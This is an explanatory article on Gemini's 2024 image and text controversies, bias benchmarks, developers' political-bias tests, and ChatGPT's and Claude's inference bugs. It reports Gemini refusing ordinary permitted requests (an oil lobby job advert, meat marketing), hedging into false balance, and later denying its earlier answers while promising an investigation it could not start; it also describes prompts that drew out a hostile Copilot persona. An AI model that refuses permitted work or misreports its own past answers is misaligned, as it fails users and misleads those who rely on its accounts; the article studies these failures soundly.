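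The paper also proves that accuracy limits evenness. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the model gives the correct one a fraction a of the time. Its answers are most even when its mistakes are spread equally over the k − 1 wrong ones. Evenness therefore cannot exceed

−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] ÷ log k

With four racial groups, a model can be perfectly even across them if it is correct 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Its evenness can be at most 0.68 when it is 70% correct, and must be 0 when it is 100% correct.

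This limit applies only when a model must be both accurate and even on the same questions. A German soldier of 1943 and a present-day mechanic are separate requests, so the proof allows a model to draw the first accurately and vary the second. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, answering in text, did well on both kinds of question about gender. It was right on 95.6% of the factual ones and scored 98.4 out of 100 for fairness on the everyday ones. It was right on only 54.6% of the factual questions about race, but the proof doesn't make such a low score unavoidable.

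The four image models did worse. Guessing would average 37.5% on factuality, and Midjourney, SDXL and FLUX all scored within about a point of that. DALL·E 3 scored 44.4% and also had the highest fairness score, 90.6. FLUX had the lowest fairness score, 61.0.

Neither score measures Gemini's fault well. A model that drew a man for every request would get a perfect score for gender fairness, because its "highest" and "lowest" portraits would match. On the factual requests, a model scores higher if it draws the same group every time it portrays homelessness, which many people would call a stereotype.

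*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the fault with DivBench, a set of 60 prompts. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave both race and gender open. Another twenty, such as "pope" and "nun", fix the gender, and the last twenty, such as "samurai", fix the race. Each model generated 100 images per prompt, and another AI model labelled the people in them.

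DivBench scores the two possible errors separately. Precision is the percentage of groups in the pictures that belong there, so it falls when a model adds people who don't fit. If pictures of popes show both men and women, only one of the two genders belongs, so precision for that prompt is 50%. Recall is the percentage of appropriate groups that appear in the pictures. If pictures of farmers show only men, precision is 100% but recall is 50%.

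Firefly had the best recall and was the only model with a marked tendency to add people who didn't fit. DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 3, Flux and several versions of Stable Diffusion rarely did so, but all showed too little variety. Firefly still came first on the combined score, and DALL·E 3 came second. That score weighs the two errors equally, but a company that had just been through Gemini's failure in February 2024 might weigh them differently.

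The benchmark also tested repairs on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding a random gender and race to every prompt increased variety but also produced people who didn't fit the context. In the more successful method, a language model repeatedly completed a sentence about what gender and descent a pope or a farmer would have, and the majority answer determined what was added to the prompt. This context-aware rewriting beat both the unaltered model and Firefly on precision and recall.

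That is the best evidence that a system can meet both demands, although the test used only 60 prompts and some of the labels are debatable. For instance, the list of prompts with a fixed race includes "Olympic medal winner". The result also supports Margaret Mitchell's view that Google should have sorted requests by context before changing them. The paper wrongly names Imagen 3 as the model behind Gemini's February 2024 pictures. The feature ran on Imagen 2, and Imagen 3 reached Gemini only with the relaunch.

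### Google's relaunch

Google announced on 28 August 2024, six months after the pause, that Gemini would draw people again. In *New in Gemini*, Google offered paying subscribers an early version, starting in English, and said more users and languages would follow. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google mentioned "technical improvements to the product", better evaluation sets and red-teaming, and warned that not every image would be perfect. It didn't describe the technical improvements or say whether Gemini still rewrote prompts to vary the people in them.

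Google's technical report on the new model, *Imagen 3* (2024), gives more detail about testing, mostly on variety. A team separate from the developers had the model draw 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. Of the people Imagen 3 drew, 59% had one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-point scale, compared with 71% for Imagen 2. The share with one of the two darkest tones rose from zero to 0.3%, and the share who looked like women rose from 30% to 36%. In a separate test during development, the share of prompts for which every picture showed the same gender fell from 50% to about 15%.

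The older model's figures also help explain what happened in February. On its own, Imagen 2 drew mostly light-skinned men. If the version Google tested was close to the one in Gemini, the image model alone is unlikely to have produced the Black and Asian soldiers, which makes the reported rewriting step more plausible.

The report gives little information about historical accuracy. Testers checked whether the pictures matched the people requested, including when a prompt named a group whose membership is defined by history or culture. Popes and German soldiers of 1943 seem to be such groups. The report states only that the model "matched user expected behavior", without giving the prompts, their number or the failure rate. Red-teamers also looked for historical inaccuracies, and outside groups ran their own tests, but the report doesn't list what any of them found.

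These tests also covered only the image model, not all of Gemini, and Google cautions that products using Imagen 3 may perform differently. If the February fault lay in the rewriting step, a clean result for the image model alone is weak evidence that the product was fixed. DivBench offers some independent support, since it found that Imagen 3 rarely added people who didn't belong, but it also tested only the model.

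### Google's newer image models

By early 2026, tests of Google's models were finding the opposite of the fault that angered people in 2024. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four open-ended prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". Each model made 1,600 pictures. A classifier labelled 95.9% of the people in Google's pictures as white, and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's. It labelled nobody in Google's pictures as Black or Asian.

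Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's results also depended heavily on wording. Its pictures showed men 99% of the time when the prompt used "a human being", but women 72.5% of the time when it used "someone".

Balestrio's racial figures are uncertain because they come from DeepFace, a classifier that misjudged race in 38% of cases when Huang and colleagues checked it. In a separate measurement of skin colour, Google's pictures had more medium tones than OpenAI's, though the women's make-up may explain some of the difference. Balestrio also used the model through Google's developer service, so the results leave out anything the Gemini app might add to a prompt.

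Tests with a different method found a similar bias. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures with US census figures for 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people in occupations by 20%. A classifier labelled somebody as Black in only 172 of the model's 15,000 pictures. The model under-represented Black people wherever their census share was above 5%, and the gaps were largest for surnames and places where that share was over 40%. For example, requests for a person from Baltimore produced a far higher share of white people than the census figure.

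Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the pictures and checked its labels on a sample of 300. The labels agreed with those of two human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other, except on Hispanic people. Gemini tended to label as Hispanic some people whom the raters saw as white, so the true excess of white people may be larger than the study reports. Of the two other models tested, Flux Schnell produced pictures about as far from the census overall as those from Google's model. Stable Diffusion 3.5's were further away, partly because they showed too few white people.

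Neither study shows whether Google deliberately reduced variety after 2024 or whether the results reflect the models' default behavior. Gemini's pictures today may also differ, since Balestrio used the versions available in January 2026, and Mucher and colleagues chose the fast, cheap version of Imagen 4. Neither study included a historical request like the one for the German soldier. *Synthetic History* (2025) does test historical images, using 30,000 pictures of everyday activities in different periods, but it compares the race and gender of the people shown with estimates of plausible proportions from a language model, which may also be wrong.

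### Repairs and the choice of a target

Some proposed repairs would not help with historical requests. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of the same name for Stable Diffusion 3. The method is unrelated to Google's Imagen. Image generators convert a prompt to numbers, and FairImagen removes the part of those numbers that distinguishes one race or gender from another. This makes pictures of professions more balanced, but moderately reduces image quality and how closely the pictures follow the prompt. However, the method's fairness score is highest when every group appears equally often, so an accurate set of pictures of popes, all of them men, would score zero on gender.

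Researchers also disagree about what an open-ended request should produce. Mucher and colleagues use the census as a benchmark but do not recommend it as a goal. They point out that only 5% of American lawyers are Black, and ask whether a model should reflect that or show a more equal profession. Mowshowitz had raised the same question about Gemini's default.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) proposes letting the user pick a target, such as equal shares, US statistics or world statistics. A language model looks up any figures it needs, records its sources and its confidence in them, and writes separate prompts in the target proportions. If the target is 20% Asian doctors, a batch of ten pictures gets two prompts for an Asian doctor. Anyone can then compare the result with the stated target, which nobody outside Google could do with Gemini in 2024.

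In tests on DALL·E 2 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, the method moved skin tones in the intended direction. It adjusts the mix across a batch of images, so it cannot show that mix to a user who asks for one picture of a doctor. When a request has no reliable statistics, Nizam and Davis default to equal shares of six skin types. This suits a prompt such as "a smiling person", but if the language model found no figures for German soldiers in 1943, the same rule would produce the kind of pictures Gemini was criticized for.

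## Gemini's text answers, February and March 2024

On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, but the row continued because users turned to its written answers. That Sunday, the election forecaster Nate Silver asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Adolf Hitler had affected society more negatively. Gemini replied that it was "not possible to say". Silver wrote on X that Google should shut the chatbot down because it was several months away from being ready.

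The software that reportedly rewrote image requests played no part in text answers, so the fault had to be in the chat model, its fine-tuning, its system prompt or the filters around it.

### What users found

Gemini's reply to Silver is an example of false balance, treating a question as open when the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. Brussels Signal's *Users keep attacking Google AI-tool, now over its text-only results* quotes another version, in which Gemini mentioned Musk's misleading statements and Hitler's responsibility for millions of deaths, then concluded that both had had "significant negative impacts in different ways". That reply included the facts needed to compare the two men but did not draw the obvious conclusion. Musk shared a screenshot of a similar exchange. A user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and Gemini answered that it was "difficult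 to say definitively", according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*.

Gemini also treated similar prompts unequally. When a user typed "I'm proud to be half-white", it responded with a warning about racism, but it called "I'm proud to be half-black" "awesome" and "wonderful". When asked to compare Hitler with Barack Obama, it called the question "inappropriate and misleading", though it had not raised that objection when asked about Musk.

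Other complaints were about false refusals. Gemini would not write a job advert for a group that lobbies for American oil and gas companies, and suggested a job in renewable energy instead. This was also unequal treatment, because it offered to help the other side of the same debate. It refused to write a marketing campaign for meat, citing Google's AI principles. It would not help to sell a goldfish, according to Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) reports that Gemini would not give the slogan of the Houthi movement, although Google's search engine would find it.

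### The answer about Narendra Modi

A government became involved after Gemini answered a user on X who asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. The user also asked similar questions about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Gemini replied that people had accused Modi of policies that some experts would call fascist. According to Scroll.in, it listed reasons including the Hindu nationalism of Modi's party and its crackdown on dissent. Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* notes that Gemini reportedly gave no clear answer about Trump or the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

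The reply attributes the charge to other people and is, on its own, a fairly ordinary summary of a dispute. The complaint of unequal treatment is stronger. On 23 February, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, said the answer broke India's rules for internet companies and several provisions of its criminal code. Google responded that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics.

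Months before a general election, India's government followed up with an advisory to AI platforms. It told them not to permit "any bias or discrimination" or endanger the electoral process, and to report what they had done to comply, according to the Internet Governance Project. A ban on any bias is hard to satisfy when a user asks whether a prime minister is a fascist, because supporters and opponents will disagree about which answer is biased. The safest course for a company is to have its chatbot decline such questions about every leader.

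### Screenshots and repeated tests

A single screenshot shows only that Gemini could give a particular answer. The comparison of Musk with Hitler is better supported, because Silver repeated another user's test and got the same evasion in different words. Mowshowitz, who collected many of these examples, reproduced the refusal to promote meat on Tuesday 27 February.

Other examples were less reliable. In one screenshot, Gemini refused to write a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos, but it wrote one when Mowshowitz asked. In another, which 2.6 million people saw, it would not make the case for having children. When Mowshowitz asked, it made the case half-heartedly and included a lecture on the environment. Google was fixing popular examples at the time, so it is hard to tell whether the original answers were flukes. The contrast between "half-white" and "half-black" comes from one user, and two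 randomly generated answers can differ for no political reason.

At least one notorious answer was reasonable. A user asked whether "minor-attracted people" are evil, and Gemini said that the attraction does not by itself make someone evil, because "attraction and action are distinct". Posts with millions of views presented this as Gemini not knowing that paedophilia is wrong, and Brussels Signal wrote that Gemini "appears to refuse to condemn paedophilia". But the user had asked about people who feel an attraction, not about the abuse of children, and criminal law also distinguishes the two.

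### How caution can produce false balance

Google published no postmortem for the text answers, so any explanation of them is an inference. A likely cause is that fine-tuning rewarded caution too broadly.

Most of the political comparisons that people ask a chatbot to make are contested, such as which of two presidents did more for the economy. The people who rate answers will often prefer one that gives both sides, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score such answers highly. Suppose it gives 1 point to a clear answer that seems fair, 0.6 to a noncommittal answer, and −5 to one that seems partisan. If one clear answer in ten seems partisan, clear answers earn an average of

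0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points

That is lower than the noncommittal answer's score, so training pushes the model towards hedging. With these invented numbers, hedging scores higher on average whenever more than about 7% of clear answers seem partisan.

A clear answer to a question about Hitler carries almost no risk and would score higher than a hedged one. But a model learns general habits from its training examples. If those examples include many contested comparisons and few easy ones, the model may learn to hedge whenever a question contains two names and the word "harm".

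Some evidence supports this explanation. Raghavan admitted that Gemini had become more cautious than Google intended, though he did so in a post about pictures. In a Stanford study described by Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models, and more users trusted answers written from a neutral stance. A company that trains on such judgments will reward neutrality. Gemini also hedged on questions unrelated to party politics. When Mowshowitz asked whether it is right or wrong to tell the truth, Gemini answered that this was complex. That answer fits a general tendency to hedge better than it fits a political instruction.

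Caution does not explain the unequal treatment, just as it did not explain why Gemini drew Chinese couples but not white ones. The cause could again be skewed training examples or a written instruction, but it could also be the pre-training text or the raters' opinions.

In the same weeks, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had nearly the opposite problem from Gemini, which was too restrained. Users could bring out a hostile, domineering persona by complaining about Copilot's supposed new name, SupremeOverlordAGI, and a supposed legal duty to worship it. Others reproduced this within a few tries, and it reminded people of Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot a year earlier. Copilot was playing a role that the prompt supplied, and few people would type that prompt by chance, whereas Gemini's faults appeared in answers to plain questions. However, a request to avoid emojis reportedly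 had a similar effect on Copilot.

### Google's response

Google fixed the best-known answers without announcing it. When NPR checked the question about Stalin, Gemini replied that he was directly responsible for millions of deaths through famines, executions and labour camps. Mowshowitz found that Gemini now described the comparison of Musk with Hitler as deeply offensive and denied ever having answered otherwise. When he quoted Silver's result, Gemini replied that there would be an investigation, although it had no way to start one.

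Such fixes are quick, but they may leave the underlying tendency in place. Mowshowitz pointed out that they also create a new problem, because once a chatbot condemns some comparisons outright, people will read more into its hedging on the rest.

On the evening of 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo about the "problematic text and image responses". *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) printed it in full. Pichai wrote that some answers had "offended our users and shown bias", and that Google would review what had happened. He claimed there was already "a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts", and promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process, "robust evals and red-teaming" and technical recommendations. He didn't explain what had caused the answers,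 and he gave no deadlines or measures of success.

In March, Google also limited which election questions Gemini would answer and referred people to its search engine for the rest. It had announced such limits in December 2023, so they were not simply a reaction to the row. The limits remove unequal treatment, since Gemini declines questions about every candidate, but they also produce many more refusals.

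### Accident or intention

Thompson had at first accused Google of distorting its models out of fear of bad press. Thompson changed this diagnosis after the text answers, because a timid company would be unlikely to let its chatbot express opinions so openly. In Stratechery, Thompson now blamed Google's culture and compared the company with Microsoft, whose employees once held a mock funeral for the iPhone to celebrate their own phone software. Thompson thought the Windows monopoly had kept Microsoft from noticing its mistake, and the search monopoly had let people at Google believe they should tell users what to think. Thompson wanted Google to remove employees with a political programme and the managers who had indulged them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

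Several former employees agreed. Shaun Maguire, who was a partner at Google's investment arm, Google Ventures, until 2019, told Block and Reingold that Gemini's failures were a symptom of a broken culture. Google Ventures called his claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". An unnamed former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, said that a model is "just a reflection of the people who trained it". Block and Reingold also reported that 88% of political donations by Google employees in 2020 went to Democrats.

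This is stronger evidence about Google as a workplace than about Gemini. Maguire worked on investments and left more than four years before the launch. The donations make it plausible that many of the people who shaped Gemini were liberal, but they don't show that anyone meant the chatbot to be liberal.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who blamed poor testing for the pictures, told an audience in San Francisco in early March that the company did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. He argued that any text model, including ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, would produce answers that feel "far left" if people tested it deeply enough. Quartz also quotes his estimate that Gemini was already "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered, a figure that does not measure how it handled questions Google had not tested.

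Albergotti likewise thought nobody at Google had wanted Gemini to equate Musk with Hitler. In his view, the company had made fixable technical errors in fine-tuning while trying to reduce bias, though its reputation might be harder to repair.

Mowshowitz suspected a mixture of accident and intention and found every possible mixture troubling. If Google wanted these answers, it was pushing its own views on users and calling the result a mistake; if not, it had failed to control how its chatbot answered very simple questions. Mowshowitz also allowed that Google might have known roughly what Gemini would do but misjudged how people would react.

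Google's internal records could settle much of this, but they aren't public. The instructions to raters would show whether anyone asked them to favour one side. Running the same questions on the model before and after fine-tuning would show whether the lean came from the text it first learned from or from later training. Test results from before the launch and a list of who saw them would show whether Google missed the bias or accepted it. Outsiders can still check Brin's claim by testing rival models, just as they could use Meta's and Adobe's pictures to check whether Google's culture explained the image fault.

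### Testing with paired prompts

The most direct way to look for unequal treatment is to give a chatbot two requests that differ only in their political direction and compare the answers. Gemini's refusal to write the oil advert suggests a pair:

- Write a job advert for an organisation that lobbies for oil and gas companies.
- Write a job advert for an organisation that lobbies for wind and solar companies.

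A human or AI grader checks whether each answer does what the user asked, whether the two are about equally detailed, and whether one contains warnings that the other lacks. Gemini would have failed in February 2024, because it refused the first request and volunteered something close to the second. A chatbot would also lose marks if it wrote both adverts but added a paragraph on climate change to the first. Testers use hundreds of pairs because a difference in any single pair could be due to chance.

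The method is poor at detecting false balance. A chatbot that calls every question complex treats both sides alike, so detecting the fault would require a separate score for evasion. The question "Musk or Hitler?" also has no natural mirror image. A test for false balance needs easy questions with known answers.

### The developers' own tests

Two of Google's competitors published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an equally charged conservative one, with a neutral one in the middle. On the border with Mexico, the conservative question says that the United States "is being invaded", while the liberal one objects to "racist border militarization".

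A GPT-5 model then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers are about subjects such as cooking and code, where such bias is unlikely to arise. OpenAI tested only its own models, so Gemini has no score.

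Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) does include Gemini. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, with tasks that range from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first:

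| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The gaps among the top four are too small to mean much. Anthropic also tested Gemini without a system prompt, so the score may not match what users of the Gemini app see. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred to the company's 2025 test and gave no new scores.

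Each developer designed its own test, chose what to count as bias and used one of its own models to grade the answers. OpenAI's grader uses the company's published rules for ChatGPT, and Anthropic trains Claude for the same even-handedness that its test measures. A model can therefore score well partly because its maker and the tester agree on what a good answer is. Anthropic's results are more persuasive where they favour a competitor, as they do with Gemini.

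Anthropic also checked its grader against others. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs, compared with the 85% agreement Anthropic found with human graders. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. A grader with that weakness might have passed some of Gemini's evasive answers in 2024.

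### Independent tests in 2026

The Washington Post ran an independent test of chatbots' political bias in June 2026, using more than two dozen questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked each model to answer in no more than 30 words and recorded whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer.

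OpenAI could not reproduce these results, and Anthropic objected that its users normally get longer answers. The word limit probably matters, since a 30-word answer has little room for a second view. The test also measures something different from paired prompts, because a model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty when asked to and still oppose it when someone asks what should happen.

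Schaul's results support Brin on one point, because they indicate that a chatbot can lean left against its maker's wishes. Grok, which Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so by a ratio of twelve to one. This weakens the case for inferring a left-wing plan from a chatbot's left-leaning answers, though Google may still have added to the lean in 2024.

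Gemini gave arguments on both sides even when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. No other model gave arguments for conquest. Some readers will see Gemini's answer as a fair summary of a debate and others will see it as false balance, and counting left and right arguments can't show who is right.

The results also depend on the country and the task. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models, including Gemini, generated about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria in several languages and found that a model's neutrality changes with the language of the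 prompt.

Fixed prompts also miss how a chatbot's memory of a particular user affects its answers. Before the American midterm elections of 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that with memory on, the answers moved slightly towards each user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a choice in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

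Balance doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

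## ChatGPT's nonsense answers and the earlier complaints of laziness

On Tuesday 20 February 2024, while the first strange pictures from Gemini were spreading on X, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with gibberish. Sean McGuire, who works for an architecture firm, posted a reply in mixed English and Spanish in which ChatGPT apologised that "the cogs en la tecla might get a bit whimsical". It then asked whether it would "glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type" and repeated "Happy listening!" over and over. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind and No One Seems to Know Why* (2024) quotes the exchange. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* mentions a long, manic essay in reply to a simple question, and a user who noticed that answers would begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense".

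Accounts of how long this lasted differ. OpenAI posted the first notice on its status page at 23:40 UTC, had identified the problem by 23:47, and reported at 07:14 the next morning that ChatGPT was operating normally, seven hours and 34 minutes after the first notice. Gizmodo puts the end at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, exactly nine hours after OpenAI's time, so one of the two probably converted the time of the same notice wrongly. Neither figure includes the time before the first notice, when users were already getting bad answers.

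OpenAI did not explain the cause until Wednesday evening, US time. When Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) was published, the company had only referred the magazine to its status page. Meanwhile, Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and critic of the technology, polled X users about what had gone wrong. Most respondents guessed "corrupted weights", meaning damage to the trained numbers that make up the model. Others suspected hackers or a hardware problem.

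### A wrong number and what follows from it

In a postmortem of only a few sentences, OpenAI said "an optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses its next token. The inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics chips. The model's weights were apparently fine. OpenAI didn't say what the optimisation was, which chips it affected, how many users got bad answers or why its tests had not caught the fault.

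A worked example shows how such an error could produce nonsense. It is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not publish the exact error. A language model gives every token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Here e is about 2.718. Suppose someone asks how to cook rice, and the answer so far is "Rinse the rice in cold". A real model would score tens of thousands of tokens, but suppose there are only four:

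| Next token | Correct score | Correct probability | Faulty score | Faulty probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 5 | 86.6% | 4 | 57.0% |
| tap | 3 | 11.7% | 3 | 21.0% |
| milk | 1 | 1.6% | 3 | 21.0% |
| piano | −2 | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0% |

With the correct scores, "water" gets e⁵, or about 148.4, out of a total of 171.4, which is a probability of 86.6%. To sample a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "water" if the number is below 0.866, "tap" if it is between 0.866 and 0.983, and one of the other two words if it is higher. If the number is 0.80, the next word is "water".

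Now suppose a faulty kernel makes the score for "water" one point too low and the scores for "milk" and "piano" two points too high. The range for "water" now ends at 0.570 and the range for "tap" at 0.780, so the same random number, 0.80, picks "milk". The formula turns a two-point error into a factor of e², or about 7.4. Because the score for "water" is also too low, "milk" becomes 13 times as likely as it should be.

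The model then has to continue "Rinse the rice in cold milk". Its predictions are sensible given the wrong word, so words about puddings and cereal become more likely and words about draining the rice less likely. If another error adds "piano" a few tokens later, the model has to continue a sentence unlike anything in its training text. Often no next token will be much more likely than the others, so a smaller error is enough to change the choice.

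This also fits the reports of answers that began well. If each token had a 1% chance of being a word like "piano", a 20-token sentence would contain no such word about four times in five, but a 300-token answer would contain none only about one time in 20.

OpenAI's phrase "slightly wrong numbers" could mean either that the probabilities were distorted or that they were right and the software then picked the wrong entry from the numbered list of tokens. ChatGPT's apology to McGuire fits distorted probabilities better, because it was odd but grammatical and almost made sense. Picking the wrong entry would probably have produced a jumble of unrelated words, since neighbouring entries in the list often have nothing to do with each other.

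### Why a sound model can fail on some chips

To produce each token, programs called kernels multiply and add a model's weights billions of times. Computers round the results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, it got 102 different totals.

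Kernels add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are processing together, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, even on a healthy service. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured such differences in four small models. The probability of the leading token typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points with one common 16-bit number format, and by less than 0.1 with a more precise one. Engineers tolerate this noise, but it prevents them from detecting a faulty kernel just by checking that its results are the same from one day to the next.

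Companies write different versions of a kernel for different chips and for different ways of splitting a model across them, and a bug in one version doesn't affect the others. If OpenAI tested its optimisation only on chips that used a sound version, the answers would have been normal, however many prompts it tried. On the affected chips, a handful of prompts might have been enough to reveal the bug, because nonsense such as "grape-turn-tooth" is easy to spot. OpenAI would have had a better chance of catching the bug if it had tested every configuration or released the change to a few users first.

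### Anthropic's fuller account of similar faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) gives the kind of detail that OpenAI had left out. It explains the infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse since August.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed work across its servers made the error much more common, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more often than average. Among customers who reached Claude through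 Google's cloud, the error affected less than 0.0004% of requests.

Another bug, in Anthropic's Claude, closely resembled ChatGPT's. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up token generation then began giving high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

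The last bug instead removed good tokens. To save time, Anthropic's software chooses only from the most likely tokens, and on TPUs it used a fast approximate method to find them. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left off the list. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem. Engineers removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault in the approximate method. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

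In the rice example, losing "water" from the list would leave "tap" with an 88% chance, and "Rinse the rice in cold tap water" is a good instruction. A fault like this usually produces a slightly worse answer that still reads well, so it can go on for weeks. OpenAI identified ChatGPT's problem within seven minutes of its first notice, but Anthropic took 30 days to correct the routing error on its own service. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that the company announced the first two fixes on 9 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

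Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations also did not run continuously on the servers customers were using, where the routing error occurred. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and the company had no good way to connect complaints on social media with recent changes to its systems.

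Even if Anthropic had run a 1,000-question test on the right servers, the drop in score would have been too small to notice. Suppose half the misrouted requests in early August failed a question they would otherwise have passed. With 0.8% of requests affected, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points. If Claude normally passes 80% of the questions, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points from one run to the next.

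Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, thought Anthropic was learning the wrong lesson by promising more evaluations of the whole model. He was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which check one small piece of code by itself. His criticism is convincing for the dropped token. A unit test could compare the fast method's list with an exact one and fail whenever the top token was missing, though it would have to use the batch sizes and settings that triggered the bug. A test of the token-picking code would not have found the misrouted requests.

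### Marcus's argument about instability

Marcus published *ChatGPT has gone berserk* in February, while ChatGPT was still producing gibberish. He declined to guess at the cause, but he saw the failure as a sign of a wider problem with generative AI, which he called "a kind of alchemy" in which companies pile up data, tinker with hidden prompts and hope for the best. He argued that these systems had never been stable and that nobody could engineer safety guarantees around them. He wanted "altogether different technologies" that people could interpret, maintain and debug.

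OpenAI's explanation is the natural reply to Marcus. Engineers introduced a bug in a software change and fixed it without retraining the model. Banks and airlines have similar software failures. Since the model worked both before the change and after the fix, the episode is weak evidence about whether its training was alchemy. The problem was also easier to debug than the vanishing-token bug in Claude.

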